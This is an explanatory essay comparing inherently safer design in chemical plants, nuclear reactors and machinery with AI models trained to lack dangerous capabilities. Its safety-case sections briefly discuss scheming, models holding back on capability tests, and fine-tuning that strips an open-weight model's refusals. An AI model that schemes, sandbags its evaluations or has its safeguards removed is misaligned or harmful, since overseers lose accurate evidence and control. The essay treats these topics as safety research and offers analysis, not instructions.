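# Inherently safer design as a precedent for AI models built without dangerous capabilities

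## What do inherent, passive and active safety mean, and what is designed AI inability?

In inherently safer design, engineers remove or reduce a hazard instead of adding equipment or procedures to control it. Chemical engineers named the approach in the late 1970s, and safety rules for machinery and nuclear power contain the same preference. Nuclear regulators have also relaxed some requirements for reactors whose safety depends on natural forces instead of pumps and operators, though designers still had to demonstrate that those forces would keep the reactors safe. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a comparable choice. They can train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and then add safeguards, or try to train a model that never acquires that ability.

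### Hazard, risk and the hierarchy of controls

A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Hazard and Risk*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), illustrates the difference with spilled water. The water is a slipping hazard to anyone who walks through the room. A barrier across the doorway lowers the risk by making a fall very unlikely, but the water is still on the floor, so the risk returns if someone moves the barrier. Mopping the floor would remove both the hazard and the risk.

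The same distinction between hazard and risk applies to an AI model. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, that ability is the hazard. The risk also depends on who can access the model, what they want from it and what safeguards are in place. A filter that blocks suspicious questions lowers the risk but doesn't remove the ability.

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels, with the preferred one first:

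1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching people, by means of barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
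5. Personal protective equipment is what workers wear, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators.

The controls are ranked in this order because the first three work without much human action, while the last two take constant effort from workers and their supervisors. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Substitutes also need to be checked for new dangers. For example, laboratories now often use toluene instead of benzene. According to the HSA page, toluene is less toxic and not classed as a carcinogen, but it can still cause severe neurological harm.

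Some AI researchers have already borrowed the ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) orders AI safeguards by where they act: first the training data, then the model, the system built around it, and finally the wider ecosystem. It treats that position as a guide to how effective a safeguard is. Long experience supports this assumption for chemicals and machines, but it still needs evidence for AI.

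### Four ways to protect a building from fire

Chemical engineers also sort protections by how they work. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) divides them into inherent, passive, active and procedural protections, and a building at risk of fire can illustrate all four.

A building that contains nothing that can burn is inherently safe from fire, because the choice of materials has eliminated the hazard. Its safety doesn't depend on a device that could fail to switch on. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the example of a plant with no combustible materials, which is safe from fire whatever else happens during an accident.

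If the building has ordinary furniture and fire-resistant walls between the rooms, a fire can start, but the walls hold it back simply by being there. This is passive safety, which works through natural laws, material properties or stored energy, without outside power, signals or forces. It can still fail, for example if a wall cracks or someone cuts a hole in it for a cable.

Sprinklers are a form of active safety, which needs an outside input such as power, a signal or a human action. The system has to detect the fire and then get water to it, so it fails if the pump is dead or a valve is closed. When it works, it limits the damage but does not prevent the fire. A fire drill is a form of procedural safety, and it protects people only if they remember what they practised.

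Hendershot considers this the usual order of reliability, though not an invariable one, and adds that real systems need most or all of the four. The use of several independent layers, so that no single failure leads to harm, is called defence in depth. The two vocabularies line up fairly well. Elimination and substitution are inherent measures, engineering controls may be passive or active, and the bottom two levels are procedural. (Hendershot puts the safety shoes of a lawn-mower operator in the procedural group, since the operator has to be trained to wear them.)

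A design can be called inherently safe only with respect to a named hazard. A building with nothing to burn can still flood. Hendershot gives the example of water-based latex paint, which is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and solvent toxicity. But the paint is so mild that microorganisms can grow in it, so the manufacturer has to add a biocide. Similarly, an AI model with no knowledge of virology may still be very good at breaking into computers.

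The boundaries between the four groups are also less clear than the fire example suggests. In a later article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Hendershot asks whether a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction counts as inherent or passive, and answers that the label does not matter if the design is appropriate. This is good advice for plant designers but less useful to regulators who intend to grant something based on the label, so nuclear authorities have written formal definitions.

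### Where a language model's abilities sit

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, that produces text. Numbers called weights record the strength of each connection. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the algorithm compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. An engineer can measure how much chlorine is in a tank, but a developer has no comparable place to look for a model's knowledge of chemistry, because it is normally spread through the same weights as the rest of what the model knows.

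The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean the data, and can already remove material they do not want the model to learn from. In pre-training, they train the model on the whole collection for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

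Fine-tuning costs far less than building a leading system from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. This low cost helps honest users, but it also helps malicious ones undo a model's refusals or teach it something its developer left out.

How easily anyone can do this depends on their access to the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, and users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The company can then monitor use, block requests and repair faults for everybody at once. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the same interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and modify it. Bengio and colleagues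 stress that releasing the weights is irreversible and that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily. The download does not include filters that run on the company's servers. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Once a stranger has a copy of the model, the developer's barriers no longer apply. Any inherent safety goes with the copy, because it depends on what the model itself can and cannot do.

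### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Aerospace and car makers use it too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a case might look like for advanced AI. The developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a set period stays below some threshold, and the paper gives 0.1% as an example.

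They sort the possible arguments into four types and explain them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument holds that the robber cannot steal the diamond in any realistic setting, perhaps because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. A control argument accepts that the robber could steal it if free, but relies on the robber being in jail. A trustworthiness argument holds that the robber is free and able to steal it, but reliably obeys the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager would be another AI system whose judgement people have good reason to trust. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a shorter version of the scheme, with inability, control and alignment as its three levels.

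Of the four, only inability depends on neither outside restraints nor the model's good disposition. That makes it the natural counterpart of inherent safety, and the only one that could still hold after the model's weights are released. But inability is hard to prove. One success shows that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly or that the model held back.

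Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that a red team, thinking like attackers, list the ways the model could cause the unacceptable outcome if every restriction on it were removed. Testing some of these directly would be dangerous, so the team devises proxy tasks, such as questions about bioweapon development, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real task. The team then fine-tunes the model on worked demonstrations to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting missed. If the model still fails, the developer has evidence of inability. The developer must also argue that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers. The second claim is hard to support because outsiders keep finding better software to wrap around a model. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, meaning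 that the model should also fail much easier versions of the task.

Google DeepMind has published a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the reasoning. DeepMind argues that a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by scheming, and that test results indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* identifies a weakness in an argument with the same structure, which did not prove that every route to harm requires both abilities.

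A developer discovers an inability of this sort by training the model, testing it and finding the ability missing. Designed inability is the lack of a dangerous capability because of how the developer built the model, for example by removing the relevant material before training. Two models might get the same low score on a virology test for different reasons. The first developer trained on everything available, and the model was not good enough. The second developer removed the virology from the training data. Only the second developer can explain the score and has a reason to expect a larger model built the same way to fail as well.

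That difference becomes more important as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence, but evidence that would not scale, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities. Designed inability might last longer than observed inability for one named subject, if a model can be excellent at most things and remain ignorant of that subject.

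Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that too many are based on the developer finding nothing wrong with the system at deployment. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues would like AI safety cases to include such decisions, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

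Designed inability needs testing as much as observed inability does, because the explanation for it can be wrong. The second developer's filter may have missed some papers, or the model may work out the missing steps from the biology it was allowed to learn. The model may also learn them later. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help with biological weapons until it is trained further on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and can infer what it lacked.

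### Two senses of credit

When engineers say that a safety feature receives credit, they may mean that the reviewer allows the safety analysis to rely on the feature, or that the reviewer relaxes a requirement because of it.

One of Hendershot's examples can show both senses of credit. A chemical reaction could reach a pressure of at most 120 pounds per square inch, and the designer puts it in a vessel built to withstand 200. A reviewer who accepts these figures gives credit in the first sense, which means the analysis can treat the vessel as strong enough to hold. The reviewer gives credit in the second sense by also agreeing that the plant can do without pressure sensors and automatic shut-offs. A cautious reviewer could give the first kind of credit without the second, accepting every figure but still asking for a sensor for defence in depth.

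AI companies have written rules that work in a similar way. Under a 2023 Anthropic standard that Clymer and colleagues cite, the company takes specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. If the model is found unable to do this, the rest of the safety case may assume that inability, and this trigger for extra security is not met. The reason the model lacks the ability does not affect the trigger.

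If a developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability by design, perhaps that should earn more credit than the model failing a test of that capability. A reviewer has to decide whether it should, and what the developer must demonstrate first. Nuclear regulators had to settle the same two questions for reactors that rely on gravity and natural circulation.

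## Why do chemical engineers remove a hazard before they control it?

On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June 1974, a cloud of cyclohexane vapour exploded at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England. The blast killed 28 workers and injured 36 others on the site, with 53 reported injuries outside it, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The toll would have been higher on a weekday, when the main office block would have been occupied.

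In March, one of the plant's six reactors had cracked and started leaking cyclohexane. The company took that reactor out of service and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. About eight weeks later the pipe failed and released an estimated 30 tons of vapour, which exploded with the energy of about 16 tons of TNT, according to AIChE's *Flixborough Case History*.

In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd call the poor engineering of this bypass the principal cause. They say the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material, or if the cyclohexane had been below its normal boiling point. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, had reached a similar view while contributing to a government enquiry after the disaster. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the explosion was so devastating because the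 process was inefficient, so the plant held a large stock of hazardous chemicals.

### Why the plant held so much cyclohexane

The plant made ingredients for nylon by blowing air through cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The reaction was slow, and pushing it further would have produced unwanted by-products. So operators let only a small part of the cyclohexane react on each pass through the reactors, then separated the product and recycled the rest.

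If 5% of the material reacts on each pass, for example, 20 tonnes have to flow through the reactors for every tonne that reacts, and 19 come out unchanged. Kletz said this recycled material got a series of "free rides".

The cyclohexane was also hot. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives the operating conditions as 155°C and 8.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. Cyclohexane normally boils at about 81°C, so only the pressure kept it liquid. When the pipe broke, the pressure fell and much of the escaping liquid turned to vapour and spray.

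Engineers call the amount of material in a plant its inventory. For a reactor running steadily, the inventory equals the flow multiplied by the time the material spends inside:

- At 10 tonnes an hour for 2 hours, the reactor holds 20 tonnes.
- At 10 tonnes an hour for 3 minutes (0.05 hours), it holds 0.5 tonnes.

Raising the conversion also reduces how much material the reactor holds. At 5% conversion, a reactor needs a flow of 10 tonnes an hour to make 0.5 tonnes of product an hour. At 50%, it needs 1 tonne an hour. If the material stays in the reactor for 2 hours, the reactor holds 2 tonnes instead of 20. The difficulty is finding chemistry or equipment that raises the conversion without spoiling the product.

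Kletz made the general argument in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which Hendershot describes in the AIChE magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress* (CEP, 2012). Kletz asked whether plants really needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, or such high temperatures and pressures. He complained that designers had given no conscious thought to how much material a plant held. He did not want to ban large inventories, and was sure that good design and operation could control them where they were essential.

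Flixborough also shows why removal should come before control. The plant's original designers could not have added a safeguard for the temporary pipe, because it did not exist when they designed the plant. A smaller inventory would have limited the damage whatever caused the leak. Keeping less material on site can also save money, because the equipment can be smaller.

### Four strategies for a safer process

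The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, groups the methods of inherently safer design into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material. Union Carbide's pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate (a chemical that a plant makes in one step and uses up in another). A leak in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that methyl isocyanate, like many other materials, was convenient but not essential to store. A stock lets one part of a plant run while another is stopped, but a plant can instead make the intermediate as needed and use it at once. After Bhopal, Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of such chemicals.

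Substitution means using a less hazardous material or reaction. For example, helium can be purified by passing it over a bed of very cold carbon, but if its impurities include more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Kletz pointed out that silica gel is less efficient but cannot burn, so using it removes the possibility of an explosion. After a state review, two water treatment plants replaced chlorine with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010).

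Moderating means using a hazardous material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. Some oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, to make ingredients for petrol. Refineries in California and other states have added a suppressant that makes it less volatile, so less of it would get into the air after a leak. The New Jersey department expects this to significantly reduce the number of people an accident would affect. However, the hydrogen fluoride is still on the site, and eliminating it would require a different process, such as one using sulphuric acid or a solid catalyst.

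Simplifying means removing complications that can lead to mistakes. Richard Santo and colleagues, in CEP (2023), describe a plant where workers found key relief valves installed backwards. The valves, which open to release excess pressure, had identical fittings on the inlet and outlet. The plant changed the fittings so that the valves could only be installed the right way round.

These strategies cannot remove every hazard. As Hendershot notes, sometimes the property that makes a material dangerous also makes it useful. Petrol has to burn, so a refinery can store less petrol but cannot make it non-flammable. Some knowledge in an AI model poses the same problem, because the biology that helps a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker.

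### How a safety analysis counts a removed hazard

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a process has enough safeguards. For each accident scenario, an analyst estimates how often the event that starts it will occur, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer will fail when needed.

Suppose that a reactor loses its cooling once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the reaction one time in ten. A separate automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of the accident is:

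0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

This is one accident every 10,000 years on average. The company compares this frequency with the highest it will accept for an accident of that severity, and adds another layer of protection if it is too high.

The multiplication works only if the layers are independent. If the alarm and the automatic shutdown rely on the same temperature sensor, one broken sensor can disable both. An analyst who counts only the shutdown gets 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year, which is ten times the frequency calculated by counting both. The failure probabilities also assume that somebody keeps testing and repairing the equipment.

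A removed hazard needs no such calculation. If a water plant has no chlorine, the analyst deletes the scenario in which its chlorine tank leaks, so there is no failure probability to estimate. The plant also no longer needs the detectors and shut-off valves that protected people from that leak. The absence of chlorine therefore earns credit in both senses, because the analyst can rely on it and the plant can do without some equipment.

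Many inherently safer designs reduce a hazard without eliminating it. In the CCPS categories, as Hendershot presents them, an inherent measure may "eliminate or greatly reduce the hazard". A reduction does not by itself justify deleting a scenario from the hazard analysis. Cutting a reactor's contents from 20 tonnes to 0.5 does not make its pipes any less likely to break, so the leak stays in the analysis, perhaps at the same frequency but with a smaller consequence. The plant may then need fewer protective layers, provided the analyst can show that the smaller leak is less serious, since half a tonne of a toxic gas can still kill people.

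Hendershot's strong reactor vessel is a less obvious case. Because the vessel is strong, the analyst may be able to delete the scenario in which the reaction bursts it, but has to reconsider if the plant changes the recipe or the vessel corrodes.

The same distinction applies to data filtering, in which AI developers remove material on a dangerous subject before training. A filter that misses some of the material only reduces the hazard, so a reviewer should keep the scenario unless the developer shows that the model learned too little to be dangerous.

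### What US law rewards and what it requires

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals. Site operators must identify the possible effects of an accident, the steps they are taking to prevent one and their emergency procedures. The program covers about 11,500 facilities, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*.

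The programme rewards inherently safer design through its thresholds. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that the rules cover sites with more than a threshold quantity of a regulated substance in a process. A plant that reduces its stock below the threshold is no longer subject to the rules for that process, though it still has a general duty under the Clean Air Act to prevent accidental releases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety standard, which protects workers, also has thresholds.

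A threshold is easy to enforce because an inspector can check how much a site holds. It is also crude, since a plant just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above. The operator doesn't have to show that the process has become safer overall.

Some authorities require plants to look for safer designs. In 2008, New Jersey extended this duty to every site covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. Operators there must update their reviews at least every five years and assess whether each alternative is feasible, but they do not have to adopt the feasible ones. Contra Costa County in California also requires reviews for certain hazardous processes.

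The federal government has changed its mind several times about whether plants must search for inherently safer technology. Some commenters asked for this duty when EPA issued its original accident-prevention rule in 1996. EPA refused, arguing that the teams who analyse process hazards already suggest such technology and that a separate duty would bring no additional benefit. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the Obama administration introduced the duty for some industries in 2017, the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and the Biden administration brought it back in 2024.

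The 2024 rule requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers to evaluate safer technologies and alternatives. Some must also assess which measures are practicable and put safeguards in place. These include refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol ingredients, plants within a mile of another covered refinery or chemical plant, and plants that have had an accident since their last hazard analysis.

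In February 2026 EPA proposed dropping these duties for existing processes and requiring an evaluation only for newly designed and built ones. The agency wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards have reduced accidents or would reduce them. It estimates that the whole package of changes would save industry at least $234.7 million a year.

EPA later extended the comment period to 11 May. On 24 September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, still described them as proposed. The 2024 rule stays in force until EPA completes a new one, but plants have until 10 May 2027 to meet its requirements on safer alternatives.

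The proposed distinction between new and existing plants makes some engineering sense. Industry groups argue that a review is much more useful during design, when a company can still change the process cheaply. Santo and colleagues agree that design offers more opportunities, but give many examples of worthwhile changes in plants already running. An AI developer also has more freedom before training, because afterward it has to retrain the model or try to remove what the model has learned.

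### How often plants make these changes

New Jersey's reviews offer some evidence of how plants respond when they must look for alternatives but may reject them. The state has summarised two rounds of reviews, most recently in its Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022).

| | 2010 summary | 2022 summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plants submitting a review | 85 | 91 |
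| Plants adopting or scheduling at least one measure | 41 (48%) | 37 (41%) |
| Measures adopted or scheduled | 143 | 118 |
| Plants that eliminated a regulated substance | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows suggest that reviews often lead to inherently safer plants, but the measures listed include leak detectors, alarms, warning labels, a closed-circuit television system and a foam system triggered by a flame detector. These may all be good investments, but under the CCPS categories they are active or procedural protections, not inherently safer design.

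Some plants made inherently safer changes without eliminating a substance. One chemical plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and began generating it on site. Another planned to cut its chlorine stock in a similar way. A water plant planned to replace anhydrous ammonia, which is nearly pure, with ammonia dissolved in water.

The elimination figures probably understate what plants have achieved over the years. Most plants had been in the state programme for a long time and may already have made the easier changes. Any plant that had eliminated all its regulated substances earlier would have left the programme and so be missing from the counts. But the totals also include measures that operators had only scheduled. Neither summary shows whether accidents became rarer, so neither supplies the data that EPA says is missing.

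When plants rejected measures they had identified, the main reason was cost. Many chemical manufacturers also had no feasible alternative to the substance they used. Kletz had already found that even a cheaper design could be hard to get accepted. His example was Higee, a compact rotating machine for separating liquids and gases, which could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. The saving was small compared with the cost of a whole project, and managers did not want to risk a delay for it.

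New Jersey's experience also shows the risk of giving a measure credit because of its label. If the state had relaxed its requirements for every measure reported as inherently safer, it would have rewarded a plant for installing cameras. A reviewer of an AI model would likewise need to check whether the training method removed the capability or only made it harder to use, rather than rely on the developer's description.

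### When removing one hazard creates or moves another

Several food plants in New Jersey gave a different reason for keeping ammonia, a toxic refrigerant. The alternatives they considered included chemicals that warm the climate or damage the ozone layer. Carbon dioxide would have required higher pressures and increased the danger of suffocation and the cost of a new system. Propane also works as a refrigerant and is much less toxic than ammonia, but it is highly flammable.

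The main objection to inherently safer design is that a change may remove one hazard but introduce another, or move the original hazard somewhere else. Pumps without seals, for example, remove one source of leaks, but Santo and colleagues warn that these pumps can heat up rapidly if they run dry, so they may need extra protection.

Smaller stocks have a similar drawback. A site that halves the size of its chlorine tank but uses chlorine at the same rate needs twice as many deliveries. Each delivery puts chlorine on the road and requires workers to connect and disconnect equipment. One New Jersey plant reported changing its storage cylinders less often as an inherently safer measure. Whether a smaller stock lowers the total risk depends on how a large leak from storage compares with many chances of a smaller leak during delivery.

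A water plant that replaces chlorine with bleach no longer has a chlorine tank that could leak, but the factory that makes the bleach may need more chlorine. Santo and colleagues therefore ask whether the change lowers the overall risk or just moves it to another site. The answer could depend on how the chlorine travels and how many people live near each site.

Defenders of inherently safer design reply that a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard, as with latex paint, and Hendershot tells designers to consider all the hazards together. This answers the charge that the concept is contradictory, but a company choosing a refrigerant still has to compare the two risks, including the risks to people outside its site.

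## What must machine makers design out before they add guards and warnings?

Machine designers have less freedom than chemical plants in New Jersey, which must look for inherently safer designs but may reject the ones they find. Designers who follow the general standard for machinery, ISO 12100 (*Safety of machinery*, 2010), start with inherently safe design, then add safeguards such as fences, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. European machinery law makes this order compulsory, and the EU's AI Act contains a looser version of it.

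### Why the order is fixed

ISO 12100 defines an inherently safe design measure as one that eliminates a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the machine's design or how it operates, without using guards or protective devices. As in the chemical industry, the hazard may remain in a milder form.

The Malaysian edition of the same text, Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), gives the reasons for putting design first. Protection built into the machine will probably keep working, but even good safeguards can fail, people bypass them, and users do not always follow instructions. Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard and the need to guard against it.

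A designer may move on to safeguards when design changes cannot practicably eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk enough. To judge this, the designer weighs four things in order of preference: the machine's safety throughout its life, its ability to do its job, its ease of use and its cost. New Jersey plants gave cost, the last of these, as their main reason for rejecting safer designs.

A design that is acceptable today may become unjustifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with less risk.

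### One machine, step by step

Suppose a company is designing a robot arm that moves metal parts from a tray to a bench. The arm could crush a worker's hand against the bench.

The designer begins with a risk assessment, setting out what the arm is for, how far it reaches, who will work near it and how people might misuse it. For example, a worker in a hurry might reach in to straighten a part while the arm is moving. The designer then looks for hazards at every stage from installation to scrapping, including cleaning and clearing jams, when people get closest to the machine.

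For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong and whether people could get out of the way in time. Standards Malaysia warns against presuming that a risk is low because there have been few or no accidents, and designers are to assume that an unprotected hazard will eventually hurt someone. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not presume that a risk is low because there has been no known misuse.

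If the risk is too high, the designer first asks whether the hazard can go. A sloping chute might deliver the parts without any arm at all. If the parts need more careful placing than a chute allows, the designer can leave a gap wide enough for a hand between the arm and the bench, or make the arm lighter, slower and weaker. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed, so slowing it down helps a great deal:

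- 20 kg moving at 2 metres a second carries ½ × 20 × 2² = 40 joules.
- 20 kg moving at 0.25 metres a second carries ½ × 20 × 0.25² = 0.625 joules.

The arm moves at one-eighth the speed, so it hits with one sixty-fourth of the energy. But a slow arm can still crush a hand if it keeps pushing, so the designer also chooses a motor too weak to do that.

Then the designer assesses the risk again and checks whether the change has created a new hazard. A lighter arm, for instance, might drop heavy parts. The designer adds any new hazard to the list and repeats the process for it.

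In this example the metal parts have sharp edges, so even a gentle arm could cut someone. The designer therefore puts a fence with an interlocked gate around the arm. The arm stops if someone opens the gate, and it cannot run while the gate is open. Closing the gate does not restart it. The same step includes an emergency stop button, which ISO 12100 calls a complementary protective measure.

If the tray inside the fence jams twenty times a shift, workers may wedge the gate switch so they can reach in without stopping the arm. Designers have to consider the temptation to bypass a safeguard, which is greatest when the safeguard slows production or is awkward to use. Here the designer could go back to the first step and move the tray outside the fence, so that nobody has to enter to clear a jam.

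Some risk remains, perhaps because a technician has to go inside to adjust the arm. The designer puts a warning on the gate and describes the safe procedure, training and protective gloves in the handbook. These instructions cannot replace a design change or a fence that would have been practicable.

The factory that buys the arm can add its own supervision, training and equipment. ISO 12100 does not rank these measures, but the NIOSH hierarchy puts administrative controls above protective equipment.

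The arm stays slow and weak even if someone later takes down the fence and throws away the handbook, just as a downloaded AI model keeps only what its developer built into it.

### A small motor or a software limit

The designer could instead use a powerful motor and limit its speed and force with software. Under ISO 12100, control system design is also part of the first step, as long as the system is reliable enough. So two arms that move identically may both qualify as inherently safe designs, although one could crush a hand if somebody changed a setting.

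The standard has extra precautions for software. Users should not be able to reprogram it unless their work requires them to, in which case the designer should restrict access to the safety functions with locks or passwords. The designer also has to identify any safety functions that are not separate from the machine's other functions. Validation uses testing and analysis to show that the parts work together correctly and that the system does nothing unintended.

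These precautions are a poor fit for language models with public weights, because users can retrain the models and dangerous knowledge is not normally stored separately. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests resembles the powerful motor with a software limit, while one that never learned the dangerous subject is more like the small motor. Someone could still fit a bigger motor, or teach the model what its developer left out, so a reviewer would want to know how much money and skill that takes.

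### The duty in European law

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. In the EU, the order of the three steps is itself a legal duty. The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, still applies in December 2026. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. (The Regulation originally gave the date as 14 January, which a correction changed, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm.)

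Both laws require manufacturers to apply the three principles "in the order given", but they word the first one differently. Under the Directive, manufacturers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design. Annex III of the Regulation, which the technical publisher Certifico reproduces, requires them to eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks. The new wording puts elimination before reduction even within the design step.

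The Regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which keep changing as they learn. Annex III requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise from the machine's intended evolution and are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to maintain its inherent safety. The manufacturer therefore has to consider how the machine could change after it leaves the factory, just as an AI developer has to consider what a model could learn in use.

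### What following a standard earns

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine complies with one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut this presumption of conformity by showing that the machine does not meet those requirements.

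For some machines, following a harmonised standard also lets the manufacturer avoid third-party assessment. Annex I of the Regulation lists products that normally need this assessment. A UK government memorandum in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains that manufacturers can assess products in Part B of the list themselves if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the relevant requirements. Assessment of Part A products must always involve a third party.

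Part A includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. EU lawmakers therefore do not give safety functions that learn the second kind of credit, a relaxed requirement. Industry groups asked the Commission in a *Joint industry position* to postpone this rule by at least 24 months. The EU did not include that postponement in its 2026 amendments to the Regulation, which Holistic AI's *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out in full.

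The Commission's guide to the Directive explains that a type-A standard such as ISO 12100 does not by itself give a full presumption of conformity. Type-A standards give principles for machines in general, type-B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine. Manufacturers benefit mostly from meeting specific requirements, and little from showing that they followed the three steps. AI developers have no comparable detailed standard for models built without a dangerous capability.

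The manufacturer also still has to assess the machine's own risks. Certifico notes that the principles in Annex III apply whatever standards a manufacturer has used. ISO 12100 allows a designer to compare a new machine with a similar one that meets its type-C standard, but not to skip the assessment. A band saw for meat may look similar to one for wood, but the designer still has to assess the risks the different material creates. A developer who argues that a new AI model is safe because it resembles an older one would face the same objection.

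The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current. According to IBF Solutions, a second draft of its replacement failed a vote in October 2025, and a third went out for public comment in August 2026.

### The looser version in the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph closely resembles the machinery rules (current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page).

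| | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible |
| Protection | Protect against risks that cannot be eliminated | Where appropriate, mitigate and control risks that cannot be eliminated |
| Information | Tell users about the remaining risks | Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training |

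Article 9(5) does not contain the words "in the order given", but it implies an order, since mitigation and control are for risks that the provider could not eliminate. The Act also treats elimination and reduction equally. Removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse both count as acting through design and development. Article 9(5) does not rank the first above the second, and it has no equivalent of ISO 12100's condition that a design measure must work without guards or protective devices.

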